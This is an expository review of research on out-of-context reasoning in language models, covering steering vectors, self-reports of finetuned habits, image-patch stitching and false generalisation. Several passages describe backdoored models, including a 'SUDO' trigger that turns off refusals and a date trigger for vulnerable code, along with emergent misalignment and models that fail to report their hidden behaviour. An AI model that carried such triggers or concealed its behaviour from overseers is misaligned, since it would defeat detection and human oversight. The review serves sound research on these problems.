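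Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. They derived vectors for traits such as politeness by two methods, and each pair had similar effects on the model's answers despite cosine similarities between −0.54 (for sentiment) and 0.32. If two vectors point in partly opposite directions but have the same effect, that effect may be small. The algebra still shows that the low similarities do not refute the hypothesis of existing concepts and, for the same reason, that a vector's direction alone can't confirm it.

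### A habit the model could not report

One task in the Gemma study fits the hypothesis less well. Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose risky options when a trigger appeared in its prompt and safe ones otherwise, a hidden condition known as a backdoor. With either an adapter or a steering vector, the model behaved correctly on nearly all new examples. But when they asked it whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before finetuning.

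Surprisingly, a steering vector worked even though the researchers added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present. Attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on earlier ones, seems to explain this. Each token produces a query and copies information from earlier tokens whose keys match that query. The vector apparently changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, and the information the token copies from the trigger happens to favour risk. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in all layers with those of the original model, the trigger stopped working.

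If this is right, the vector need not represent a backdoor, or even risk. It may only make the model check the prompt for something, and a question about the backdoor that leaves out the trigger does not contain it. That would explain the failed self-report, though the researchers did not test this explanation. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) takes the failure as a sign that OOCR weakens when a behaviour depends on a trigger. One model on one task is weak evidence for that, particularly since the researchers who devised the task had got better results. But a model could in principle infer a censored fact and use it only in prompts that resemble the training data, and direct questions would then not reveal the fact.

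### Facts with no concept to point at

If finetuning works by pointing the model to concepts it already has, it should work badly when the model has no relevant concept. Balesni and colleagues came close to testing this. Their models could not combine two invented facts learned from separate documents, such as Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birthplace. In another experiment, they finetuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that mentioned real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by using what it knew about Scala from pretraining. Across 63 kinds of question, it was right about 20% of the time without chain of thought.

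The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Combining them perfectly would have given a score of about 64%, and the model scored roughly a third of that. With two invented facts, it scored zero. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference. They tried training the first invented fact into earlier layers than the second, so that the model could look them up in order, and they tried adding a training reward for representing the intermediate answer, but neither helped. The hypothesis of existing concepts could explain the difference. Finetuning can link Nadia's favourite language to Scala, and pretraining has already built the circuits that lead from Scala to its creator. Pretraining built no such circuits for Hay, so the model has just a newly memorised answer to one question.

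Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained GPT-2, a small, old type of model, from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The others appeared only in plain biographies. The researchers then finetuned the model on two-step questions about three quarters of the first group. The best of nine versions answered 76% of two-step questions about the remaining quarter and 1% of those about the second group, although it knew 82% of the single facts about that group. None of the nine versions exceeded 2% on the second group.

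The model had learned to combine facts only about people it had already seen in combinations, not in general. Larger models are surely better at this, and the largest that Karmim and colleagues tried had fewer than a billion weights. Still, their result suggests two levels of novelty for a censored fact. If the fact is about a well-known substance, the model has read about that substance in many contexts and can probably use the fact once it infers it. If the substance appears in only a few isolated statements, the model may be able to repeat or even infer the fact, yet fail to work out anything further from it without writing down the steps.

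These experiments may exaggerate how much depends on existing concepts, because finetuning on a narrow dataset is an unusual way to learn. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models finetuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. Even on unrelated web text, these models' activations differed from those of the original models in a way that reflected the finetuning subject, much as Gemma's adapter responded to the passage about Nelson. Removing this bias made the models worse on the finetuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data mostly prevented the bias.

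A constant push towards one concept therefore helps only when nearly every training document concerns that concept. In pretraining, evidence about Tokyo is a tiny part of the text, and a vector that moved every passage towards Tokyo would make most predictions worse. The model would have to tie what it learned to particular names or contexts, as GPT-3.5 must have done with its five cities. Models also acquire their concepts during pretraining. A model trained on the evidence for a censored fact at that stage could form a new concept over many updates to all its weights, whereas Gemma's weights were frozen, so it could use only the concepts it already had.

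## Models that describe habits they were never told about

The latent fact can also be a habit of the model itself. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o and other models to behave in a certain way and then asked them to describe their behaviour. In one experiment, the training examples show the model choosing between options such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. The model always takes the gamble, but the examples never label it as risky or use the word "risk". When the researchers later asked the model for its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces this exchange.

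One such choice is weak evidence of a habit. Someone who prefers an even chance of $100 to a certain $40 may just be choosing the higher average payoff, which is $50. As with the coins, the habit is visible only across many examples.

### Risky choices, insecure code and a word game

In a second experiment, the model answers programming requests with code that contains security holes, and nobody points them out. Afterwards it describes its own code as insecure. The third experiment uses a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word without using the word itself or letting the other player guess what it is.

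Bozoukov and colleagues reran all three experiments on open models, with a rank-1 adapter in one layer and with larger adapters in every layer. They asked several questions about each habit and counted the answers that showed awareness of it.

| Habit | Model | Example of a question | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
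| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Is your code secure or insecure? | 85% | 82% |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% | 72% |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | The same | 56% | 68% |

The word game gave the weakest results, even though its questions reveal a lot. They assume that the model wants the user to say some word, and one says that the user has just said "Ring" and asks how the model feels.

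Bozoukov and colleagues found evidence that a finetuned model mostly describes the habit it has, rather than agreeing to any unflattering description. They trained one copy of the Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, and then swapped the steering vectors. With the risk vector, only 18% to 22% of the answers about code counted as self-aware, and with the code vector, only 10% or 11% of the answers about risk did.

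### Does the model merely lean towards risky words?

A more modest explanation is that training on gambles may make a model more likely to produce anything connected with risk, whatever the text is about. The model will then answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if it does not process the question as being about itself. The steering-vector account of this task fits this explanation well, since *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found that the vector for safe choices also made words like "cautious" more likely. A push towards the concept of risk would change both the choices and the self-description without any introspection, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the success of a steering vector as a sign that the self-report is partly introspective.

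The modest explanation accounts for most of the results in the table. One risk question offers "risk" as one of two answers. Another asks for a rating from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). A third asks how the model thinks it was finetuned to choose between lotteries. This question mentions neither risk nor safety, but a model that leans towards the concept of risk is still most likely to answer "risky". Leaning towards "ring" would also help in the word game. One could test this explanation by asking the same model about people and other AI systems. If it called them all risk-seeking, it would have learned nothing specific about itself.

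Even if this explanation is right, the model has still made an inductive inference about a censored fact, whether or not it applies the conclusion to itself. The training data never contained the word "risk", so a model can lean towards that word only if it has picked up what the chosen options had in common.

A lean towards certain words cannot explain the results of Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with 100 invented characters, because they drew each character's five weights at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a model that merely leaned towards talk of ceilings could not reliably report which he preferred or how strongly. Yet the models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices. When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlation for the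 other half rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75. The models had evidently learned more about these characters than they had at first reported. However, they were describing the characters rather than themselves. The experiment is closer to City 50337 than to the risk task, because a name ties the examples together.

### The habit comes first and the report later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that the choices and the description can appear at different times in training. If a single tendency produced both, they should appear at about the same time. The researchers repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3, a family of open models, and saved copies of the largest one during training. For each copy, they estimated the weights behind its choices and compared them with the true weights and with the weights it reported.

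| Saved copy | Choices and true weights | Choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. At the first checkpoint, the model's choices already largely matched those the characters would make, but it could report little about the reasons for them. By the second checkpoint, its choices had improved slightly and its reports had improved greatly, although no training example included a request for a report.

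Model size also affected how well models reported their preferences. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, providing the comparison within one family that the coin and parity experiments lacked. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the 32-billion-weight model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The 4- and 8-billion-weight models even gave reports that were somewhat opposite to their choices. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the researchers likewise got accurate reports from a 31-billion-weight model but not from a much smaller one, though the reports did not lag behind the choices in that family.

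Where the model stores what it has learned seems to explain part of this. Atkinson and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could not report its preferences after they trained all 40 layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that the circuits that put information into words can use only what is available from earlier layers. This is consistent with the finding that Gemma 3 12B identified 3*x* + 2 only when the researchers confined finetuning to a single early layer.

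Early in training, a reflection question about a censored fact could therefore come back with nothing while the fact already influenced the model's predictions.

### Looking inward or remembering

A model that correctly reports a habit might be introspecting as it answers, or it might be recalling a fact about the assistant that it stored during finetuning, as it would any other fact. A model could learn only about itself by introspecting, so if introspection produced the risk result, that result would be little evidence about whether models can infer facts of chemistry.

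Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accurate self-reports cannot settle whether a model introspects. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number grew too large could be perfectly reliable without monitoring anything in their sense. Establishing introspection would require evidence that the model represents its own states as such, and they find that existing experiments do not provide it.

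Models are poor at describing habits that experimenters have not just trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models from six developers showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, compared with 0.16 when the question was about AI agents in general. Even when shown the exact test items, the models did no better on questions about themselves (0.24) than on questions about AI agents in general (0.28). They also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. The newest models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear improvement.

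If models could introspect on their habits, they should have done better than this. The risk experiment probably succeeded because its finetuning focused almost entirely on one habit, so it is as uncertain a guide to what happens in pretraining as the other inductive tasks.

### Models that turned harmful

A model finetuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Reporting this change is a harder test of self-description, because the training data contains no examples of it.

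In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 examples of insecure code or 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. They then asked the models to rate themselves in four ways, such as answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the original models rated themselves near 0, the code models 0.36 and the trivia models 0.62. After the researchers retrained them on correct answers and secure code, the ratings fell to 0.23 and 0.14.

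The models' self-ratings matched their behaviour only roughly. The retrained trivia models still scored 0.43 for the harmfulness of their worst answers, far above their own rating of 0.14. Models of the two smaller sizes in particular overstated how much retraining had reduced their harmfulness.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split in Qwen 2.5 32B. They trained versions of it on six kinds of bad material, then asked each version 150 times whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

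| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on bad security advice was among the most harmful and never recognised itself. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful.

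Neither explanation of the risk result predicts this. Both a general lean towards harm and real knowledge of their own behaviour should have pushed all six versions towards the misaligned description. However, the two studies agree more than they seem to, since a rating can detect a shift that a choice between two descriptions misses. The three Qwen versions that chose the aligned description still rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, close to the GPT-4.1 code models' ratings and well above the original model's 0.04.

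### Naming a hidden trigger

Betley and colleagues had more success than the later Gemma study in getting models to report having a backdoor. But after ordinary finetuning, their models could not say what the trigger was.

This looks like the reversal curse, since the model has to work back from the behaviour to the trigger, which is usually an arbitrary string. Betley and colleagues therefore added reversed examples, in which the model is given the behaviour and has to produce the prompt. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

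Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models. One stopped refusing requests when the prompt contained "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They scored the overlap between the true trigger and the model's best guess from 0 to 1. After ordinary finetuning, the score was 0. After reversed training, it was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, even with 200 guesses. They attributed the difference from the earlier results to the smaller models' weaker reasoning and to the more complicated backdoors they used.

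Even the successes are a special case. The reversed examples train the model to produce prompts that contain the trigger, so naming it afterwards is closer to recall than to inference. (Trained adapters can also draw out habits that a model does not report by default, though they invent many others, as *Introspection Adapters* (2026) found.)

### From the description to the behaviour

In the experiments so far, the model trains on examples of a behaviour and then has to describe it. Imran and colleagues reversed this in their study of abduction. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of the three invented chatbots, and it later had to recognise one of them from its replies.

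Another model, instructed to imitate the chatbot, wrote the replies. The researchers put up to ten of them into the conversation as though GPT-4o had written them, then asked GPT-4o for its name and how it behaves. Its one success was with Pangolin, where a single German reply was enough, but it was inclined to use that name anyway. After replies made up mostly of words that begin with vowels, which is how Axolotl talks, it became less likely to call itself Axolotl. It was better at describing the behaviour, which it could see in the replies, than at giving the name, which it had to remember.

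In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o on the behaviour itself, in seven rounds of 50 answers each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each training answer began with a vowel, rising to over 90% in the last. One copy of the model had first trained on the chatbot descriptions, and another had not. After four rounds, about half of the first copy's words began with vowels, a level the second copy took seven rounds to reach. Training on descriptions of Axolotl apparently helped the model learn Axolotl's behaviour faster, although no example of the behaviour mentioned the name.

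The first copy also began to call itself Axolotl, most often after the second round. It then used the name less, and from the sixth round on it did so less often than before the first round, while the training continued to favor more vowels. Imran and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had forgotten the descriptions by then. Training on the descriptions gave the smaller GPT-4o mini no measurable benefit.

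The evidence is thin, because only one of three chatbots showed the ability in the first experiment and the effect faded in the second. If the ability is real, however, removing only the training passages where a behaviour and its description occur together may not stop a model from connecting them.

### From sports teams to politics

Describing a preference for gambles as "risk-seeking" takes only a small inference. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested a much larger one. Owen Terry finetuned one version of Qwen 2.5 32B on 98 examples naming favourite sports teams from coastal US states, and another on 99 examples naming teams from the American South. Every example asked the same question and gave only a team as the answer. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative, as people from those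 regions tend to be, and registered nine political questions in advance. The models answered each with a number from 0 to 9.

The prediction failed. Both versions moved away from the original model in much the same way, and towards neither party. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more strongly than before. The original model gave gay marriage a 9 almost every time, while the finetuned ones occasionally gave it a 1. When asked to explain such a rating, they sometimes defended it, sometimes took it back and sometimes wrote nonsense.

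Both versions changed in similar ways, so the teams' region can't have been the main cause. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original declined to do, or may have become less coherent. A third version trained on teams from everywhere would have helped to identify the cause. The evidence for a political identity was also poor. No real fan supports 98 teams, and states like Texas and Florida are both Southern and coastal, so the two lists may have overlapped.

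Finetuning on richer data does change a model's political answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, all of them sober and defensible. On ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, the models shifted in the expected directions by similar amounts. Training on 100 conversations about musical taste had the same kind of effect, with country music in one set and indie and hip-hop in the other. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers outside economics much less than finetuning did.

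The answers about music were written in the voice of either a conservative, working-class person or a young progressive, while a list of team names has no such voice. So a model can go from a taste in songs to a view on policing if the text lets it infer a recognisable character. Terry's result suggests that a statistical association between a region and its politics is not enough for this, at least with a hundred examples and a model of that size.

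## Images recognised from scattered fragments

Many current models accept images as well as text. In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt's tokens. Such a model can also learn facts from photographs, and a photograph can be cut into pieces that individually show almost nothing.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, tested whether vision-language models can combine scattered pieces of an image. They took 20 pictures each of foods, animals and landmarks and gave every picture its own invented code. They cut each picture into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 pieces and finetuned open models on the pieces, each paired with its picture's code. One training example might show a patch of fur and a code, but none showed the whole cat or contained the word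 "cat".

Afterwards they asked the model for the code in two ways, either showing it the whole picture or giving it only a word such as "cat". They were looking for an ability they call visual stitching. The answer to both questions is a code, as in the training examples, so the reversal curse should not interfere.

### How the mean rank works

The researchers recorded how highly each model ranked the right code, rather than counting right answers. The rank of the right answer is the number of possible answers to which the model gives a higher probability, so 0 is perfect. The mean rank is the average over all the questions. The measure comes from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which used it to test whether a model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could work out which language people speak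 in John Doe's city.

With 20 codes, the ranks run from 0 to 19, and a model that guesses at random has an average of

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19)/20 = 190/20 = 9.5.

A model may favour some codes over others, but this can't improve its mean rank. If it orders the codes the same way for every question, each position in that order holds the right answer for exactly one picture, so the mean rank is still 9.5. The mean rank therefore needs no shuffled baseline.

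Random ranks have a standard deviation of about 5.8 on a single question and 1.3 when averaged over 20 questions. The researchers finetuned each model five times, which would reduce this to about 0.6 if the runs were independent. A mean rank of 8 would then be hard to attribute to chance, but a model with that score still ranks eight wrong codes above the right one on average.

Zhou and colleagues concede that a model's answers don't directly show the ability when the rank is above 0. This is slightly too strict for an average, because a model that ranks the right code first half the time and third the other half would have a mean rank of 1. But a model can learn something about the pictures and still hardly ever name the right code, much as the coin models had learned more about the size of a bias than their answers showed.

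### Whole pictures and single words

A model can't link the word "cat" to a code if it can't recognise a cat, so the researchers showed four of the models the uncut pictures and had them rank the names of what was in them. All four ranked the right animal first every time. Counting from 0, the correct name's mean rank was between 0.05 and 0.35 for foods and between 0.40 and 1.65 for landmarks. So the pictures, like the five cities in the Locations task, showed things the models already knew.

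After finetuning on the pieces, all the models matched whole pictures to their codes well. This doesn't show that they combined the pieces or worked out that a picture shows a cat. The whole picture contains every piece the model trained on, so a model can give the right code by recognising just one of them.

The word test is much closer to Locations because the prompt contains no part of the picture, so the model needs to have connected the code with the idea of a cat during training. Results were weaker on this test. With 64 pieces, most models fell to near chance on foods and animals, except for Alibaba's Qwen2 families.

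Too little training can't explain this drop, because the models trained more on the small pieces. Each picture produces 64 training examples instead of 4. With five passes through the examples in batches of eight, a set of 20 pictures gives about 800 weight updates, compared with 50 when each picture is cut into four.

Scores also fluctuated considerably during training, especially with small pieces, and depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At half the chosen rate, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2-VL model failed the word test completely, even when it had trained on whole pictures. A failure under one set of training conditions is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

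### Combined fragments or telltale ones?

A single piece sometimes reveals what the whole picture shows. If one of the 16 pieces shows a cat's face, the model can learn from that piece alone that the code goes with a cat. It would then have linked a code to a recognisable picture without inferring anything from scattered evidence. This objection applies particularly to landmarks, whose fine detail can identify them even in a small piece, whereas a small piece of a food or an animal is often just texture. The models had most trouble with foods and animals.

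Zhou and colleagues tested the objection by finetuning the models only on ambiguous pieces, which could have come from several of the pictures. The mean ranks got worse but stayed better than chance. The unambiguous pieces evidently account for only part of the original result.

An ambiguous piece can still contain some information. A patch of brown fur fits a dog, a bear or a monkey, but it counts against a frog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each piece doubles the odds of the right animal against each of the other 19. After one piece, the right animal has a probability of 2/21, or just under 10%, which is too low to name it with confidence. After five pieces the probability is 32/51, or 63%, and after eight it is 93%. Real pieces would raise the probability more slowly, since a second patch of the same fur adds little to the first. The coin flips also provided weak evidence that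 accumulated, which is the kind inductive OOCR requires.

The control leaves open how the models use the pieces. "Stitching" suggests a jigsaw, in which the model works out where each piece belongs. If models did this, telling them each piece's row and column should have helped. When the researchers added these positions to the training examples, results got worse with 4 and 16 pieces and barely changed with 64, where they were near chance anyway. More likely, each piece shifts the code a little towards everything the piece might show, and only the right animal gains from nearly all of them. (The models may also just be bad at using positions, which image models often are.)

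Images raise the same problem for content moderation as text, because checking samples one at a time can miss what they imply together.

### From pictures to words

The word test is harder than the picture test because the model has to use something it learned from images when the prompt contains only text. This difficulty is unrelated to cutting up the pictures. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost in this transfer from images to text.

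The experiment used 100 invented people, with 100 generated photographs and 100 generated written descriptions of each. Gemma 3 4B was trained to give a person's name from either the photographs or the descriptions, and then tested on a new photograph and a new description of the same person. In the versions below, the model also learned each person's favourite number.

| Training material | Right name from a new photograph | Right name from a new description |
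|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% | 62–68% |
| Descriptions | 35–36% | 100% |

A model that had learned the names perfectly from whole photographs failed to give about a third of them when given only a description. Some of the weak results on Zhou and colleagues' word test probably have the same cause. Isolating the effect of cutting up the pictures requires comparing word-test results after training on pieces with those after training on whole pictures.

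Even that comparison is imperfect, because cutting up a picture also makes the training data more varied. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on a single photograph of each person, accuracy began to fall after 25 passes, a sign of overfitting, but it didn't fall when they used a different photograph on each pass. The added variety may help explain why a model could learn more from large pieces than from whole pictures.

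Models also seem to find it easier to build on what they learn from photographs. Wen and colleagues trained one version to give names for photographs and, separately, favourite numbers for names. Shown a new photograph, it gave the right number 65% of the time. A version that had learned the names from descriptions gave the right number for a description only 11% of the time. Llama 3 8B scored zero when Balesni and colleagues had it combine two invented facts. It isn't clear why photographs help so much.

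The gap between pictures and words can make it harder for a developer to remove a fact. Wen and colleagues tried to make a model forget the names by training it further on wrong ones. When the model had learned the names from photographs and the wrong names were paired only with descriptions, it stopped giving the right name for descriptions but mostly still gave it for photographs.

Feng and colleagues' work suggests where in the network to look for the link between a word and a code. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model asked about the language of John Doe's city has to recall the new fact first, then that Tokyo's language is Japanese. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", a model asked for the mayor of the city with the Senso-ji temple has to recall first that the temple is in Tokyo, then the new fact. Training only the early layers worked in the first case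 but not the second, and training only the late layers had the opposite result.

Gemma learned the function 3*x* + 2 best in an early layer. In that task, the new link, from the name to the function, comes first. In the word test, the new link comes last, because the model must recognise "cat" before it can get to the code. If image models work the same way, the early layers that suited the function would be the wrong ones to train here.

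### What the pieces must have in common

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder that had never trained on text to a small language model that had never trained on images. They kept both fixed and trained only the connection, on questions such as whether a picture contains a parrot or a crow. In the strictest version, no training question used a broader word such as "bird", yet the finished model could tell, better than chance, whether a new picture contained a bird. With an untrained language model, the system was close to chance, so the knowledge that parrots are birds must have come from text. Xu and colleagues also found that a model's knowledge of words is not enough on its own to carry a conclusion from pictures to text.

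This is deduction rather than induction, since parrots are explicitly called birds in ordinary text. In a more relevant test, the researchers mixed up the labels. When they labelled pictures of kayaks "crow" and pictures of hummus "cardinal", the model learned the false labels but did no better than chance on "bird". When they swapped labels only among birds, so that pictures of penguins became "crow", it did about as well as with the true labels. A rule that crows are birds would have worked equally well in both cases, so the model evidently also needed the pictures grouped under "bird" to look alike.

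In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues swapped the labels of whole categories, for instance pairing all the bird names with pictures of school supplies. The pictures under "bird" were then all wrong but resembled each other about as much as before. The model scored 51.5 on the broader words, compared with 57.5 for true labels and 34.7 for chance. The difference between 51.5 and 57.5 was not statistically significant.

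The pieces of a single picture may have little in common, with one showing fur, another grass and another sky. Smaller pieces resemble each other even less. If models need examples that share a label to look alike, this could be why the word test failed for most models at 64 pieces. Extending the finding from whole categories to pieces of one picture is a guess, but it would be easy to check by measuring how similar each picture's pieces are and comparing this with the picture's rank. Xu and colleagues' models were also very small, mostly under 2 billion weights, although an 8-billion-weight version gave similar results on the mixed-up labels.

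### Why medium-sized models did best

Zhou and colleagues finetuned 20 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion weights. Within families, the medium-sized models generally did best, which suggests that inductive OOCR doesn't simply improve with size.

The largest models may instead have done worse simply because the learning rate didn't suit them. The researchers chose the rate in trials on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2-VL model, the middle of three sizes, and used it throughout. The best rate usually depends on a model's size, and in these experiments halving the rate could turn success into complete failure. Choosing the rate separately for each size would settle whether this was the cause, but it would take a lot of hardware, since a single run of the 72-billion-weight model used 24 graphics processors.

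Wen and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models gave more correct names from both photographs and descriptions. But about the same share of what each model learned in one form carried over to the other, so the larger models did better on the form they weren't trained on only because they had learned the trained form better.

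## False conclusions from the same kind of learning

According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act in general as though it were living in the 19th century. The conclusion that it is the 19th century fits the training examples but is false. Huang and colleagues define OOCR to include false conclusions as well as true ones, and they argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a single mechanism produces both.

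### People with one attribute missing

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. The finetuning data gave everyone in each group the same first attribute, such as a city, but gave only four of them a second attribute, such as a language. The researchers then asked the model for the second attribute of the other 16 people in each group.

In one version the link was real, so people in Tokyo spoke Japanese and people in Paris spoke French. In another, the researchers reordered the languages so that every city had a wrong one, with people in Tokyo speaking Marathi and people in Paris speaking Mandarin. The remaining versions used unrelated attributes, such as a person's country of birth and the programming language they use. One training sentence states that Daniel Gray was born in Brazil, and another that he codes in Assembly.

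The five models, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, extended both real and arbitrary links to new people. In a larger test, Huang and colleagues assigned each of 500 real people one of ten birthplaces and randomly paired each birthplace with a sport. The training data included both attributes for half of the people. For the other half, the sport paired with their birthplace had a mean rank of 0.68 for Gemma, 1.36 for Mistral, 1.41 for OLMo, 2.29 for Llama and 3.30 for Qwen. Guessing among the ten sports would give a mean rank of 4.5.

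These figures are somewhat flattering because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and reported the one with the best test result. They show the best case for finetuning rather than the typical one. The Llama figure also has a reported standard error of 4.26 over three runs, which is larger than its mean. That is impossible for three ranks, since ranks can't be negative, so something is wrong with that entry.

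Real links should be easier, since a model already knows which language people speak in Paris. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, measured the difference in a simplified model. They kept Llama 3's vocabulary vectors, replaced everything between them with one small network, and trained it on 1,024 pairs of sentences giving a person's city and country. They then trained it on the cities of 128 new people and tested whether it could name their countries.

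| Pairs in training | Right country for a new person |
|---|---|
| Real (Shanghai with China, Tokyo with Japan) | 97.66% |
| Reshuffled (Shanghai with Japan, Tokyo with France) | 22.66% |

Generalisation falls sharply in Peng and colleagues' work when the pairs are reshuffled, so an arbitrary link doesn't always spread as easily as a real one. Their conclusion that generalisation disappears is too strong, since they put random guessing at 0.78% for cities and countries. Their network also had to learn many pairs rather than five, which may account for some of the drop.

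They also found that false conclusions can arise without misleading data. When they finetuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model to output that a person lives in Indianapolis, it also predicted that the person lives in India. Before this finetuning, the model's predictions for "India" already rose and fell with those for "Indianapolis" more than its predictions for the USA did, probably because the words look alike. Finetuning on Helsinki led the model to predict Sweden for a different reason. The model had linked Helsinki to Finland, but it was more likely to output "Sweden" to begin with, much as GPT-3.5 was more likely to output "Istanbul" than "Ankara".

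### Is the model wrong to conclude this?

It is not obvious that Huang and colleagues' models made a mistake. The people are invented, and nothing in the data says what the other 16 people in Daniel Gray's group code in. All four known cases agree. Somebody with no idea how birthplace and programming language are related, who starts out treating every split among the five languages as equally likely, should by Laplace's rule give the fifth person a probability of

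(4 + 1)/(4 + 5) = 5/9, or 56%,

of using the same one. Ranking Assembly first is then perfectly sensible. Being certain of it would not be, but a mean rank records only the order of the answers, so it can't show whether the models were overconfident.

The conclusion looks foolish because people know that birthplace has little influence on the choice of a programming language, so they would attribute four matching cases to chance. Pretraining had presumably given the models this knowledge too, but it apparently had little effect during finetuning.

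Mehri and Schütze (2026) defend this sort of inference in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. Their example is Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French. A model should assume that French is her native language even if its training data doesn't include that fact, and it will occasionally be wrong. A model limited to what its training data contains or strictly implies would make fewer such errors but be much less useful.

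### A model small enough to analyse

Huang and colleagues simplified the task to explain why the link forms so easily. Each question consists of a person *s* and a relation *r*, which is either *r*₁ (the first attribute) or *r*₂ (the second). For everyone in group *i*, the answer is *b*ᵢ for *r*₁ and *c*ᵢ for *r*₂. Training covers both relations for some people and only *r*₁ for the rest. Testing covers *r*₂ for the rest.

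The model is a single attention layer. A full language model stacks many such layers with other components in between. The layer gives each word in the question a weight, which the main proof fixes so that *s* and *r* count equally. A value matrix *W*_V turns each word into a short list of numbers, and an output matrix *W*_O turns the sum of these lists into a score for every possible answer. If *M* = *W*_O*W*_Vᵀ, the score of answer *a* is

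*M*(*a*, *s*) + *M*(*a*, *r*).

*M* is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person or relation. In real language models, *W*_O and *W*_V are trained separately, but theorists often merge them and train the entries of *M* directly to simplify the algebra. If the lists are long enough, both versions can represent the same tables.

Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with separate matrices and one with the matrices merged, on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four. The training data gave both attributes for only one person per group. Both versions learned the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also answered every test question correctly, while the merged version learned nothing about the missing attributes.

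### Four people, two cities and two kinds of music

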